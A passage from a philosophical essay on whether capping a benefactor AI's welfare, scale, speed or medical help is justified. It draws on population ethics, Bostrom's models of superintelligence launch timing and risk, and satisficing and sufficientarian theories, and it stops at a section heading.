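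This defence covers the original decision, but not the AI's later conduct. Suppose the AI could still lift the cap in year 200. The people alive then already exist, and keeping the cap makes their lives worse than they could be. Although they can't object that the cap was imposed before they were conceived, they can object that the AI is still enforcing it. A permanent welfare cap therefore avoids this complaint only if nobody can reverse it. A scale cap doesn't have this problem, because each time the AI renews it, the people it keeps out of existence are still not there to object.

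Frick thinks there is a reason against the original decision too. Under his *selection requirement*, if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create a happier person rather than a less happy one. He derives this from the claim that, once a person exists, we have reason to want her life to go as well as possible. The requirement applies only to a choice between ways of creating people and gives no reason to create anyone, so it counts against a welfare cap but not against a scale cap. Frick allows that, for any one person, the reason to turn a very happy life into an extremely happy one may be weaker than the reason to turn a moderately happy life into a very happy one. This would weaken the objection to a high welfare cap, though on his view there is always some reason to go further. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*,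 offers a rival explanation of why the woman should wait even though she need not have a child at all.

### Whether neutrality is consistent

Broome's main objection is that neutrality about new lives is hard to combine with other things we believe. Suppose "neutral" means that adding happy people leaves the world exactly as good as before. Adding the 990 billion people at welfare level 5 would then be as good as the cap, and so would adding the same people at level 8. The two expansions would therefore be equally good, even though the level 8 expansion is better for 990 billion people and worse for nobody.

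The natural reply is that neutral options don't have to be equally good. Two careers can be so different that neither is better, even after a small pay rise in one of them. The same might be true of expansion and the cap. But Broome argues that such neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel real losses. The table gives an example.

| Future | Welfare of the ten billion | Welfare of the other 990 billion |
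|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10 | They never exist |
| Plain expansion | 10 | 5 |
| Rich expansion | 9 | 8 |

Rich expansion is surely better than plain expansion, since 990 billion people gain three units each and ten billion lose one. So rich expansion can't be worse than the cap, because plain expansion would then be worse than the cap too, and neutrality rules that out. Yet rich expansion harms all ten billion existing people, and the only thing offsetting that harm is the addition of supposedly neutral lives. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes the general problem as being neutral about too many things, perhaps even between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

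A defender could give up ranking the three futures in a single order. She could hold that the AI ought to choose the cap over rich expansion, and rich expansion over plain expansion, but may choose either when the options are the cap and plain expansion. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, accepts that the asymmetry strongly suggests patterns like this. He draws on voting theory, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. A serious drawback is that what the AI ought to do may depend on which other options it has. Premise 5 also needs each future to have a value that we can multiply by its probability, and futures that can't be put in a single order don't have such values.

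### How the asymmetry handles risk

Any civilisation of a trillion people would contain some miserable lives. In a small example from Thomas, Adam has a good life whatever happens, and we could add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. If we did, only Abel could complain, so it seems we ought to create none of them. By the same reasoning, we should welcome extinction because it would prevent all future bad lives.

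Thomas doesn't find this compelling. Following Joshua Gert, he distinguishes reasons that require us to do something from reasons that merely justify doing it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create the three of them, but they may justify it. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, builds a person-affecting view on a similar distinction and argues that this view also solves Parfit's problem.

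Risk raises the same question for a single child. Suppose the AI could create one person with a 99 per cent chance of a good life and a 1 per cent chance of a miserable one. Thomas proposes three principles that turn such gambles into choices without risk:

- Scaling up a choice makes no difference, so we can replace the one person with a hundred who would all share the same fate.
- Only each person's own odds matter, so we can rearrange their luck until exactly one of the hundred is miserable however things turn out.
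- It doesn't matter who is who, so we can suppose that the same one is always miserable.

The gamble is then equivalent to creating, with certainty, 99 people with good lives and one with a miserable life. Anyone who would permit that should permit the gamble.

Thomas sketches a theory that compares two options by adding up three things. The first is the effect on people who exist either way. The second is the difference in welfare between the remaining people in each option, counting only as many on each side as the smaller option contains. The third is any misery among the surplus people in the larger option. When there is risk, the theory uses expected numbers and expected total welfare.

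Suppose a cap on both welfare and scale leads to ten billion future people at level 6, and the alternative is a trillion different people at level 9. On the theory, which compares only ten billion people from each outcome, the loss is 30 billion units. On the total view, the loss is 8.94 trillion units, about 300 times as much. In the original case, where the cap affects only the number of people, the theory implies no loss.

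The theory also implies that the AI would have to impose the cap if expansion made the ten billion existing people even slightly worse off. Thomas calls such views *hard* and thinks they are probably the most popular. On a *soft* view, the newcomers' good lives could justify that loss, and the AI could choose either way. Someone who adopts a hard view to defend a permanent scale cap may therefore be committed to saying that the cap is compulsory. If expansion instead made existing people slightly better off, the theory would require expansion.

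### The case for the missing lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the two wars differed much more, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion. Thomas considers a future of 10¹⁶ people. A one-in-a-million chance of that many lives amounts to ten billion expected lives, which is more than the number of people now alive.

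Jonathan Glover imagines a drug that makes everybody infertile, and so happy that they don't mind being the last generation. Taking it would harm nobody alive, but Glover still thinks it would be wrong. Someone who rejects premise 4 without replacing it must say that taking the drug is fine, and that a universe full of wonderful lives is no better than a lifeless one, which is very hard to accept.

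*Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, another online post, summarizes a broader argument by Greaves and MacAskill. Because the future is so large in expectation, they think it plausible that we can do more good by influencing the very long run than the near future, even though distant effects are less certain. This argument needs something like premise 4 if we do that good by making the future larger, but Frick's selection requirement may be enough if we do it by making future people's lives better.

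The AI in our example doesn't end humanity, though, and showing that extinction is bad doesn't yet show that staying small is bad. James Lenman argues that if extra generations made the world better, extra people in the present generation would too. He doesn't believe extra people now would make it better, so he concludes that, apart from the interests of those affected, it doesn't matter whether humanity ends sooner or later. Gregory Kavka accepts the parallel but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if God could create either one planet of happy people or two, it would be better to create two. A scale cap is a choice of one planet over two, so the objection to the cap depends more on Kavka's judgement than on Parfit's or Glover's.

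Frick rejects the parallel. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a language or a species may be, and that we should cherish such things and keep them going. Someone can want Aboriginal Australian culture to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible. On this view, humanity should last but need not be large. This answers Glover without implying that a scale cap is wrong, unless confinement makes extinction more likely, as Ord's point about independent settlements suggests it could.

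### Unfinished projects and traditions

People alive now may also have their own reasons to regret a small future. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our activities, such as cancer research and keeping up a tradition, would lose much of their purpose if humanity were about to end. Frick replies that this concern fades after a few generations, whereas we care about threats thousands of years away.

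Under a scale cap, new generations would still be born, so most projects and traditions could continue, except those that depend on expansion. A permanent ban on leaving the solar system would defeat people who had devoted their lives to reaching the stars, and it would end a long tradition of exploration. This would be a real loss, but it doesn't grow with the number of stars. A few dozen ships might satisfy the explorers, and a cap could allow them.

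Other writers, including Kavka, compare early extinction to the death of a child, and a cap might seem to stunt humanity in a similar way. Lenman replies that history has no natural shape of the kind a life has. Frick agrees, since humanity is not a person and has no projects beyond those of its members.

### Which caps remain exposed

Rejecting premise 4 most helps the case for a permanent scale cap. On the total view, such a cap loses nearly everything, but without premise 4 it is no loss if it makes no existing person worse off. Rejecting the premise also helps the case for a temporary scale cap, because the potential lives that Bostrom counted for each second of delay are no longer a reason against it.

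Limits on medicine are harder to justify on a person-affecting view than on the total view, where births could make up for deaths. A new baby doesn't compensate a patient for dying of something the AI could have cured. A speed cap is open to the same objection, because the delay harms people who are already waiting. For as long as the AI is able to lift a welfare cap, it must be able to justify the cap to each generation living under it.

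The asymmetry can also make a cap harder to defend. Thomas notes that many views of this kind support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even if doing so makes people today somewhat worse off. Suppose a benefactor AI stays in the solar system while someone careless about suffering settles the rest of the galaxy. On these views, the AI needs a good reason for not preventing the resulting misery, even though it did nothing wrong by not creating more happy people.

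## What a cap would cost people already alive

A second form of the objection to caps doesn't depend on possible people: a benefactor AI could make the lives of people already alive far longer and better, and a cap would prevent that.

### Why the living have a reason to hurry

In the last part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what utilitarians with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive at the time would live long enough to use the resources of other stars, sudden extinction would deprive each of the world's roughly six billion people of an average of 40 years of life. Bostrom put this loss in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not outweigh all other causes.

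But he thought it rash to assume that nobody will last that long. People have been so bad at forecasting technology that, in his view, we should put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes at about 1 per cent or higher. If survivors could live for a billion subjective years, a 1 per cent chance of that would be worth ten million years on average, far more than the 40 years a person might ordinarily have left.

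A person-affecting utilitarian can lose that prize in two ways. Humanity may go extinct, or it may spread to the stars only after everyone now alive has died of old age. Total utilitarians can put safety first because they care only that somebody eventually gets to the stars, but person-affecting utilitarians have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die waiting.

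### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026) tries to work out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, which may kill her, though the disease will if she does nothing. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

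In his simplest model, people launch the AI now or never. They have an average of 40 years left without it. If they launch it and survive, they keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, for as long as they live, which gives them an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

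The general formula also allows for quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without the AI and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Someone with a constant death rate *m* can expect 1/*m* more years, so the choice is between *q*₀/*m*₀ for certain and *q*₁/*m*₁ with probability 1 − *x*. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀).

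If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise to nearly 99 per cent. But the threshold depends heavily on how many years the AI adds. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, and their quality of life stayed the same, it would be 33 per cent.

### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom supposes that research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile, people go on dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year, and those who die before the launch never get the longer life. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

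(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If it is already lower than that, waiting does more harm than good. The table applies the formula to an AI that would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
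| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits make sense when research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

These figures probably overstate the harm of a short delay. At a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 22 per cent of people would die within ten years. But 170,000 deaths a day add up to roughly 8 per cent of the world's population over ten years, because most people are still some way from old age. A more realistic death rate, low at first and rising later, would strengthen the case for a longer wait.

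Bostrom then adds pure time discounting at 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an expected 40 years of life are worth about 18 years at full weight and 1,400 are worth about 33. The threshold in the launch-or-never model falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. (Whether such discounting is reasonable is the subject of "Whether later benefits count for less.")

The effect on timing can be either a shorter or a longer wait. The next table gives the best wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

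| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

An impatient person prefers to wait if the AI only makes lives longer. Most of the benefit is then centuries away, where discounting shrinks it, while the risk of dying at the launch is close and keeps nearly its full weight. If the AI would also make life much better straight away, her impatience becomes a reason to launch earlier, because each year of delay postpones something she wants soon. But however good the new life would be, the best wait in this example never falls below about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

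Each extra year may also matter less as a life gets longer. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. Bostrom represents this by making the value of *x* years proportional to *x* to the power 1 − *γ*, where *γ* measures how quickly extra years lose value. Health economists' estimates suggest a *γ* of about 0.26, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss unless a win multiplied her remaining years by more than about two and a half.

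Without discounting, diminishing returns lower the launch-or-never threshold only to about 93 per cent. In the second table, they lengthen the 6.7-year wait to a little over eight years. But applying the same curve to a life of 1,400 years is a guess, because nobody has data on how people value their thousandth year.

### Who loses most from delay

Waiting is worse for some people than for others. Old and sick people may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if an early launch goes wrong. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch than counting everyone's gains equally does.

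Bostrom rejects the argument that old people are better off in one respect because they have already had more life. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the drug merely because he has lived for less time. Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which would give the two equal claims.

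He expects that people in rich countries who are now about 80 will have the shortest total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. So comparing total lifespans also favours speed in rich countries, though infant deaths make the answer less clear in poor ones.

A speed cap that gives everyone time to adjust would therefore suit the young and comfortable best, while the old and sick would bear most of the harm. Yudkowsky's exemption for people in need of rescue would remove much of this unfairness if dying of old age counts as needing rescue.

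### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a sufficiently capable AI from any pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the AI exists, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after weeks or months, once they have solved the easier problems.

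He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning build the AI quickly, then pause before full deployment. The best pause is often months or a few years long. In some scenarios it is worth hurrying the building stage to reach the productive pause sooner. In one case where the AI would otherwise take five years to build, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

The length of the pause can also depend on evidence. In another version of the model, the finished AI's risk is unknown and could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers test the AI at intervals, and the probability that it fails each test equals its current risk. A test at the outset would lower their estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent if the AI passed, and raise it to about 80 if it failed. Launching early if the AI keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing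 does better than fixing a date in advance. A temporary cap could likewise end when the evidence is good enough.

One reader of the paper worried that people who care only about the living would postpone the launch forever, because the best wait might be three years today and still three years next year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because research reduces the risk in the meantime. After one year of the 9.4-year wait in the first table, the formula gives a remaining wait of 8.4 years.

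Bostrom describes a more realistic way for the launch to be delayed indefinitely. If the people who control it are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then another group with its own reasons for delay may be in charge. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant organisation could keep postponing. A temporary cap carries the same danger if its administrators are healthy enough to wait.

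Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early to be useful, drive research into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He sees less danger when the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up. He says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

### Capping medicine and capping expansion

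Bostrom compares launching an AI with waiting to launch it, but he doesn't model launching one with a cap. The figures here adapt his method to that case and are only illustrative.

Suppose a capped AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody at launch and would otherwise give them an average of 100 more years of life, which makes an expected 95 years. An uncapped AI would give them 1,400 more years if they survived its launch, but it might be more dangerous. The table shows how dangerous the uncapped AI can be before people alive today should prefer the capped one.

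| How extra years count | The uncapped AI is better if its risk is below |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 93% |
| Diminishing returns, *γ* = 0.26, no time discounting | 86.5% |
| 3% time discounting, no diminishing returns | 27% |
| Years beyond 100 add nothing | 5% |

This cap would deprive each person already alive of 1,300 years of life, or about ten trillion years altogether. On the total view that is a small loss, since by Bostrom's biological estimate a delay of a hundredth of a second in settling the supercluster would lose more. But the loss falls on people who already exist, and the cap looks terrible if longer life is worth much at all to them.

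The threshold is high only because the cap limits medicine. Suppose the capped AI is allowed to cure ageing but not to send ships to other stars. Both AIs then offer 1,400 years of life, so in every row of the table the uncapped one is better only if its risk is below 5 per cent. Someone who cares only about length of life would therefore accept no extra risk to settle the galaxy.

Cosmic resources might still make her life better in other ways, though in 2003 Bostrom was unsure by how much. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that extra resources soon stop helping. But advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers or a much longer subjective life, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why those benefits must diminish. If they didn't diminish, even a small chance of settling the supercluster would be worth an astronomical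 amount to people alive today.

A scale cap at the edge of the solar system would still leave people already alive with enormous resources. If each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, as Bostrom estimates, the Sun alone could give each of ten billion people the computing power of a million billion brains. Other stars would matter to them only if they could benefit from more than that. Distance reduces the loss further. Someone who stayed at home for 1,400 years could get nothing back from a settlement more than 700 light-years away, because the ship out and the signal back would each take more than 700 years. So a scale cap could deprive living people of little, even if a cap on medicine shortened their lives by centuries.

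A welfare cap can harm people already alive as much as a limit on medicine can. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula values a life at its quality multiplied by its length. Holding the quality of a 1,400-year life to a tenth of what it could be would therefore lose as much value as shortening that life to 140 years at full quality.

Exempting medicine also makes a long temporary cap easier to accept. Bostrom points out that if aging were about to slow by 90 per cent, people might reasonably wait 50 years for a very safe AI, because those 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than ten years do now. He suggests the medicine could come from less advanced AI or from specialized uses of a more advanced one. A capped benefactor could also provide it.

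In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years if people can expect 40 more years of life. It is about 17 years if they can expect 100 more, and about 50 if they can expect 1,000. After 50 years, the risk is below 0.3 per cent. Bostrom finds that life expectancy has a smaller effect on the best wait when he adds discounting and assumes that most safety progress comes early. Extending lives to allow a longer wait works only if the AI can provide the medicine without creating the danger that the cap is meant to guard against.

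### Whether a life can have had enough years

Only in the last row of the earlier table does the capped AI win whenever it is safer. Defending a cap on medicine that way requires believing that years of life beyond a certain point add nothing. Bostrom considers a view like this, which he calls the *full cup*. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer makes nobody significantly better off, just as it is no use pouring more into a full cup.

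The full-cup view differs from the *fair innings* view in medical ethics, which gives priority for treatment to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. If a lifespan of 500 years became normal, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but the full cup would stay at about 70.

On the full-cup view, the best launch date is much later, because extending life matters much less, although improving it still matters. The young have the most to lose from a dangerous launch because they have not yet had their 70 years, while the old have little at stake either way. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off would therefore give more weight to the young, who are better served by waiting.

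Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the conditions that usually accompany it. Many old people today are ill, in pain or lonely, so they may well gain little from further years. It doesn't follow that they would gain little from centuries of youthful health among friends and family who also expected to live on.

He adds that many old people value more life even as things are. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People making decisions on their behalf underestimated how unwilling the patients were to trade away time. Survivors who were asked again a year later were even less willing.

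That is good evidence against a cup that is full at 70. It is much weaker evidence that someone would want a thousand more years, since the patients were deciding about one. A more cautious defender could say that the cup does fill, but later than Bostrom's critics of long life suppose. That still wouldn't justify the cap in the example. If extra years stopped adding value after 200, the uncapped AI would be better at any risk below about 52 per cent, and if they stopped after 500, at any risk below 81 per cent.

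Someone who feels her life is complete at 100 can decline treatment herself, so the AI doesn't need to withhold it from everyone else. A cap on medicine would also stop people who still had plans from carrying them out.

### What the count of life-years leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He finds it strange that Bostrom, who is known for his concern with the far future, considers only people alive today, and he objects that even their preferences get little attention. Haggstrom cares about future generations, but the models leave out his concern for them because they don't exist yet. He thinks most people would find it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent.

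Other readers made a similar point in online discussion of the paper, saying that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and in some cases want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for children in the paper. He expects it to be roughly cancelled out by concern for elderly parents, because the first favours a later launch and the second an earlier one. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he had planned to include but left out to avoid making the paper longer. He said he might never write it.

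That wish could change the results a great deal. One reader suggested adjusting the model to assume that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the row of the first table where the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best wait is 8.8 years and life expectancy is about 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that would allow a wait of about 22 years and cut the risk at launch from 32 per cent to 16. Even modest concern for people not yet born can therefore justify a much longer temporary cap than the needs of the living alone would.

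The 97 per cent figure drew a sharper criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A reader pointed out that, under the model, a proposal with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is then as good as one that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse, since the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

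Bostrom answered that he never meant 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. That figure is only the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy in a model that omits many important factors, some of which he adds later. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers were the same, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal lives. The reader replied that the later models also support launching at high risks, as in the 32 per cent case.

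The reader's criticism counts against using expected life-years as the only test of a launch. It weakens the case against a cap on medicine less, because that case doesn't depend on a 97 per cent risk. If an uncapped AI were about as safe as a capped one, removing the cap would involve no comparable gamble, and patients would still die without their cures under a cap.

Bostrom also said in the discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible and complicated view, and that each part's implications are worth working out separately. Haggstrom had expected such an answer. He calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may nevertheless act on. Some of Bostrom's wording does encourage such conclusions. In his conclusion,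 he says without qualification that the right comparison for developing superintelligence is surgery for a fatal condition, although a patient risks only her own life.

A patient also gets to decide whether to have the operation. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. The demand for consent also applies to caps. A company or government that permanently prevented an AI from curing ageing would be making a decision about the lifespan of everyone alive, and few of them would have had any say in it.

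## Whether a great loss of value makes the cap wrong

Suppose premises 1 to 5 are true, so that a permanent cap would make the future far worse. According to premise 6, choosing the cap is therefore wrong, but most people don't make that inference in ordinary life. A woman who spends Saturday in her garden could have done more good at a soup kitchen, but hardly anyone would say she did something wrong. To reject premise 6, a defender of caps must explain why she did nothing wrong, and the explanation must also apply to a benefactor AI.

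### Good enough when better is free

On Slote's *satisficing consequentialism*, an act can be right because its results are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones. One of his examples is a hotel manager who finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She gives them a free cabin, choosing the first on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether a nicer one is empty. Slote thinks she has been as benevolent as she needs to be.

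This case is appealing partly because checking takes time. Suppose both keys are on the desk, the nicer cabin costs the hotel no more, and the manager knows this. Pettit's objection then applies to her, as it does to a benefactor AI, because the better cabin is also good enough and she has no reason to prefer the worse one.

Ben Bradley raised a more damaging problem in 2006. Suppose a value of 100 is good enough, and people would reach 130 if the agent did nothing. The theory permits the agent to intervene and lower them to 100, because that outcome is still good enough. Defining "enough" as a share of the best available outcome doesn't help. If the share is 80 per cent, the agent may still lower them to 104. Likewise, if a cap treats common-sense utopia as good enough, the AI may choose not to settle space, but it may also destroy the ships of anyone who tries to.

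In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell repairs the theory by applying the threshold to the burden on the agent instead of the outcome. Under his principle, *constrained maximizing*, an act is permissible only if no alternative does more good at a burden that is either acceptable or no greater than the act's own. Suppose morality can require a burden of at most 10 units, and someone has four options.

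| Option | Burden | Good done | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | No, because B does more at an acceptable burden |
| B | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 30 | 60 | No, because D does more at the same burden |
| D | 30 | 200 | Yes, and beyond what duty requires |

Nobody may now lower people from 130 to 100, because doing nothing would be better and no harder. But if an AI sacrifices nothing whatever it does, all its options have a burden of zero, so only the best one is permissible. Chappell accepts this result for people too. If the best act carries no burden, he thinks it is obligatory, not *supererogatory* (good but beyond the call of duty). Otherwise someone could go beyond the call of duty by lazing in a chair, if enough good came of it.

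The repaired theory therefore leaves the gardener free and gives the AI no freedom at all.

### What remains of the excuse

The usual objection to maximizing is that it is too demanding. Peter Singer's argument about famine, for example, seems to require us to give until a further gift would hurt us more than it helped anyone else. David Sobel replied that the poor lose even more when the rich keep their money, so it is unclear why we don't call that too demanding. The same reply applies to a cap, because a patient who goes without a cure suffers far more than an AI would by providing one.

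Chappell answers Sobel by measuring demands in willpower instead of welfare. He imagines someone who could save many lives by giving away part of her savings but has never considered doing so. In a second version, she has set up the payment while sleepwalking, has grown used to the idea in her dreams, and only has to refrain from cancelling it. She would give the same amount in both versions, but Chappell thinks the second demand is easier to meet. Critics object that this theory could excuse even murder if the killer needed enough willpower to hold back. Chappell answers such worries by raising the limit on effort for people who care too little about others.

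An AI might have an excuse for doing less good if it could suffer or had projects of its own. But Chappell also thinks the limit should depend on the stakes, so nobody may do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. On this view, an AI with a small interest in being left alone would still have to cure ageing if that took only slightly more effort.

In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell discusses another objection to maximizing, one that doesn't depend on how much the agent must sacrifice. We don't normally call an act wrong just because it falls slightly short of the best, and it would be mad to get angry about a penny lost in Utopia. A defender of caps could say that people in common-sense utopia are doing splendidly and that the AI is withholding only the equivalent of pennies. That fairly describes some welfare caps, but if premises 1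 to 5 are true, a permanent scale cap forfeits the equivalent of up to 10²² utopias.

In the same paper, Chappell distinguishes two senses of "ought". The first concerns what we have most reason to do, and in this sense he is a maximizer. The second concerns obligation, which he connects with blame, so an act is wrong if it shows too little concern for others. A consequentialist would accept premise 6 almost automatically in the first sense. In the second sense, the premise depends on what a decent agent might do, and a decent agent who could help billions of people without giving anything up would help them.

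*Scalar* consequentialists don't call acts wrong, only better or worse than others. If Joe gives an extra $500 to an effective charity and Jane gives an extra $499, Joe's gift does slightly more good, even if Jane's takes her past some threshold for acting rightly. Premise 6 is false on this view. But the cap is still astronomically worse than the alternative, so a scalar consequentialist who cares about doing good will choose the alternative. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that neither satisficing nor scalar consequentialism is really less demanding than maximizing. If so, they may not excuse even human givers.

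### What the designers can say

The people who set the cap are human and can get tired. If building an uncapped AI would take them twenty more years of hard work, they may permissibly decline, just as a talented student may decline to become a surgeon.

Their excuse is weaker if the AI would help without limit unless somebody installed a cap. Like the sleepwalker, they would then only have to leave things alone. Installing the cap also takes extra work, so they can't claim that omitting it would exhaust them.

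The designers might have something to lose from the AI's help, such as their influence or a world they find familiar. Samuel Scheffler has argued that each of us may give our own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. Suppose a thousand designers would each lose a century of life by lifting a cap on medicine, and may count each of their own years as a million of anyone else's. Their loss comes to 100 billion weighted years. In the earlier example, a cap on medicine deprived people already alive of about ten trillion years, a hundred times as much. So even an extremely generous allowance for self-interest doesn't justify the cap.

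Designers can better defend the cap by saying that some decisions aren't theirs to make. A company that builds an AI doctor has no obvious duty to make it settle the galaxy as well, and may reasonably think it has no authority to do so. This justifies capping the company's own AI, but not stopping other people from building an uncapped one, which would take even more authority.

### Enough, and what lies above it

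Another way to resist premise 6 is to consider how much the recipients already have. The philosopher Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) divides Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency into two claims, and her *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024) restates them. The *positive thesis* is that everyone should have enough to be free of deprivation. The *negative thesis* is that other distributive principles, such as equality or priority for the worse off, don't apply once everyone has enough.

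The negative thesis concerns only how we divide benefits, so it doesn't justify a welfare cap. Someone can accept it and still want everybody to have as much as possible. In Casal's example, sufficiency gives us no further reason to feed a starving stranger once she has eaten enough, but we may have other reasons to keep helping her. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt wrote that having enough means meeting a standard, not reaching a limit.

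In his version, Roger Crisp imagines an impartial and compassionate observer who would give priority to the worse off only when they are badly off. If the observer could give fine wine to either the rich or the super-rich, he would see no special reason to favour the rich, but it doesn't follow that he should pour the wine away. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the basic idea just as modestly, as giving at least *some* priority to people below a privileged level of well-being.

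To defend a cap, a sufficientarian has to go further and hold that gains above the threshold don't matter at all. Casal rejects even the weaker negative thesis. Suppose everyone has enough, and the AI can give a billion people another fifty years of life. If it chooses the billion who already have the most, a strict sufficientarian can't object, although the choice seems plainly unfair. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes Casal's conclusion that sufficiency principles can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

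Shields keeps the threshold and drops the negative thesis. He thinks our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but don't disappear (the *shift thesis*). In a later exchange, Shields (2017) holds that sufficientarianism has good prospects only in versions where distribution still matters above the threshold, but for different reasons. Timmer (2021) reports that philosophers now define sufficientarianism as the positive thesis together with either the negative thesis or the shift thesis.

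A shift in weight reduces the loss from a cap, but the loss may still be large. Suppose each of a person's first 80 good years has a weight of 1 and each later one has a weight of 0.01. The 1,300 extra years that each person would lose under a cap on medicine then count as much as 13 years at full weight, or about 100 billion such years for everyone alive. The shift reduces the loss from a scale cap even less. If the people a scale cap keeps out of existence count at all, most of what they miss isn't a surplus, because they never get their first 80 years. Some sufficientarians would have a particular reason to regret keeping these people out of existence. Casal mentions Edward Page, who favours maximizing the number of people above the threshold, and the simplest way for a powerful AI to raise that number might be to create more people.

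Giving absolute priority to people below the threshold doesn't justify a cap either. That priority settles conflicts between their claims and other people's, and once everyone has enough, no such conflicts remain. Even a slight reason to do more then favours doing more. But the conflicts might never end, because rare diseases and freak accidents will keep pushing a few people below the threshold. An AI under this rule would spend all its spare effort on harder and harder cases and do nothing for anyone else. In practice, the threshold would then cap what the AI does for everyone else, though not because anyone thought they had enough.

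### Reasons to stop at enough

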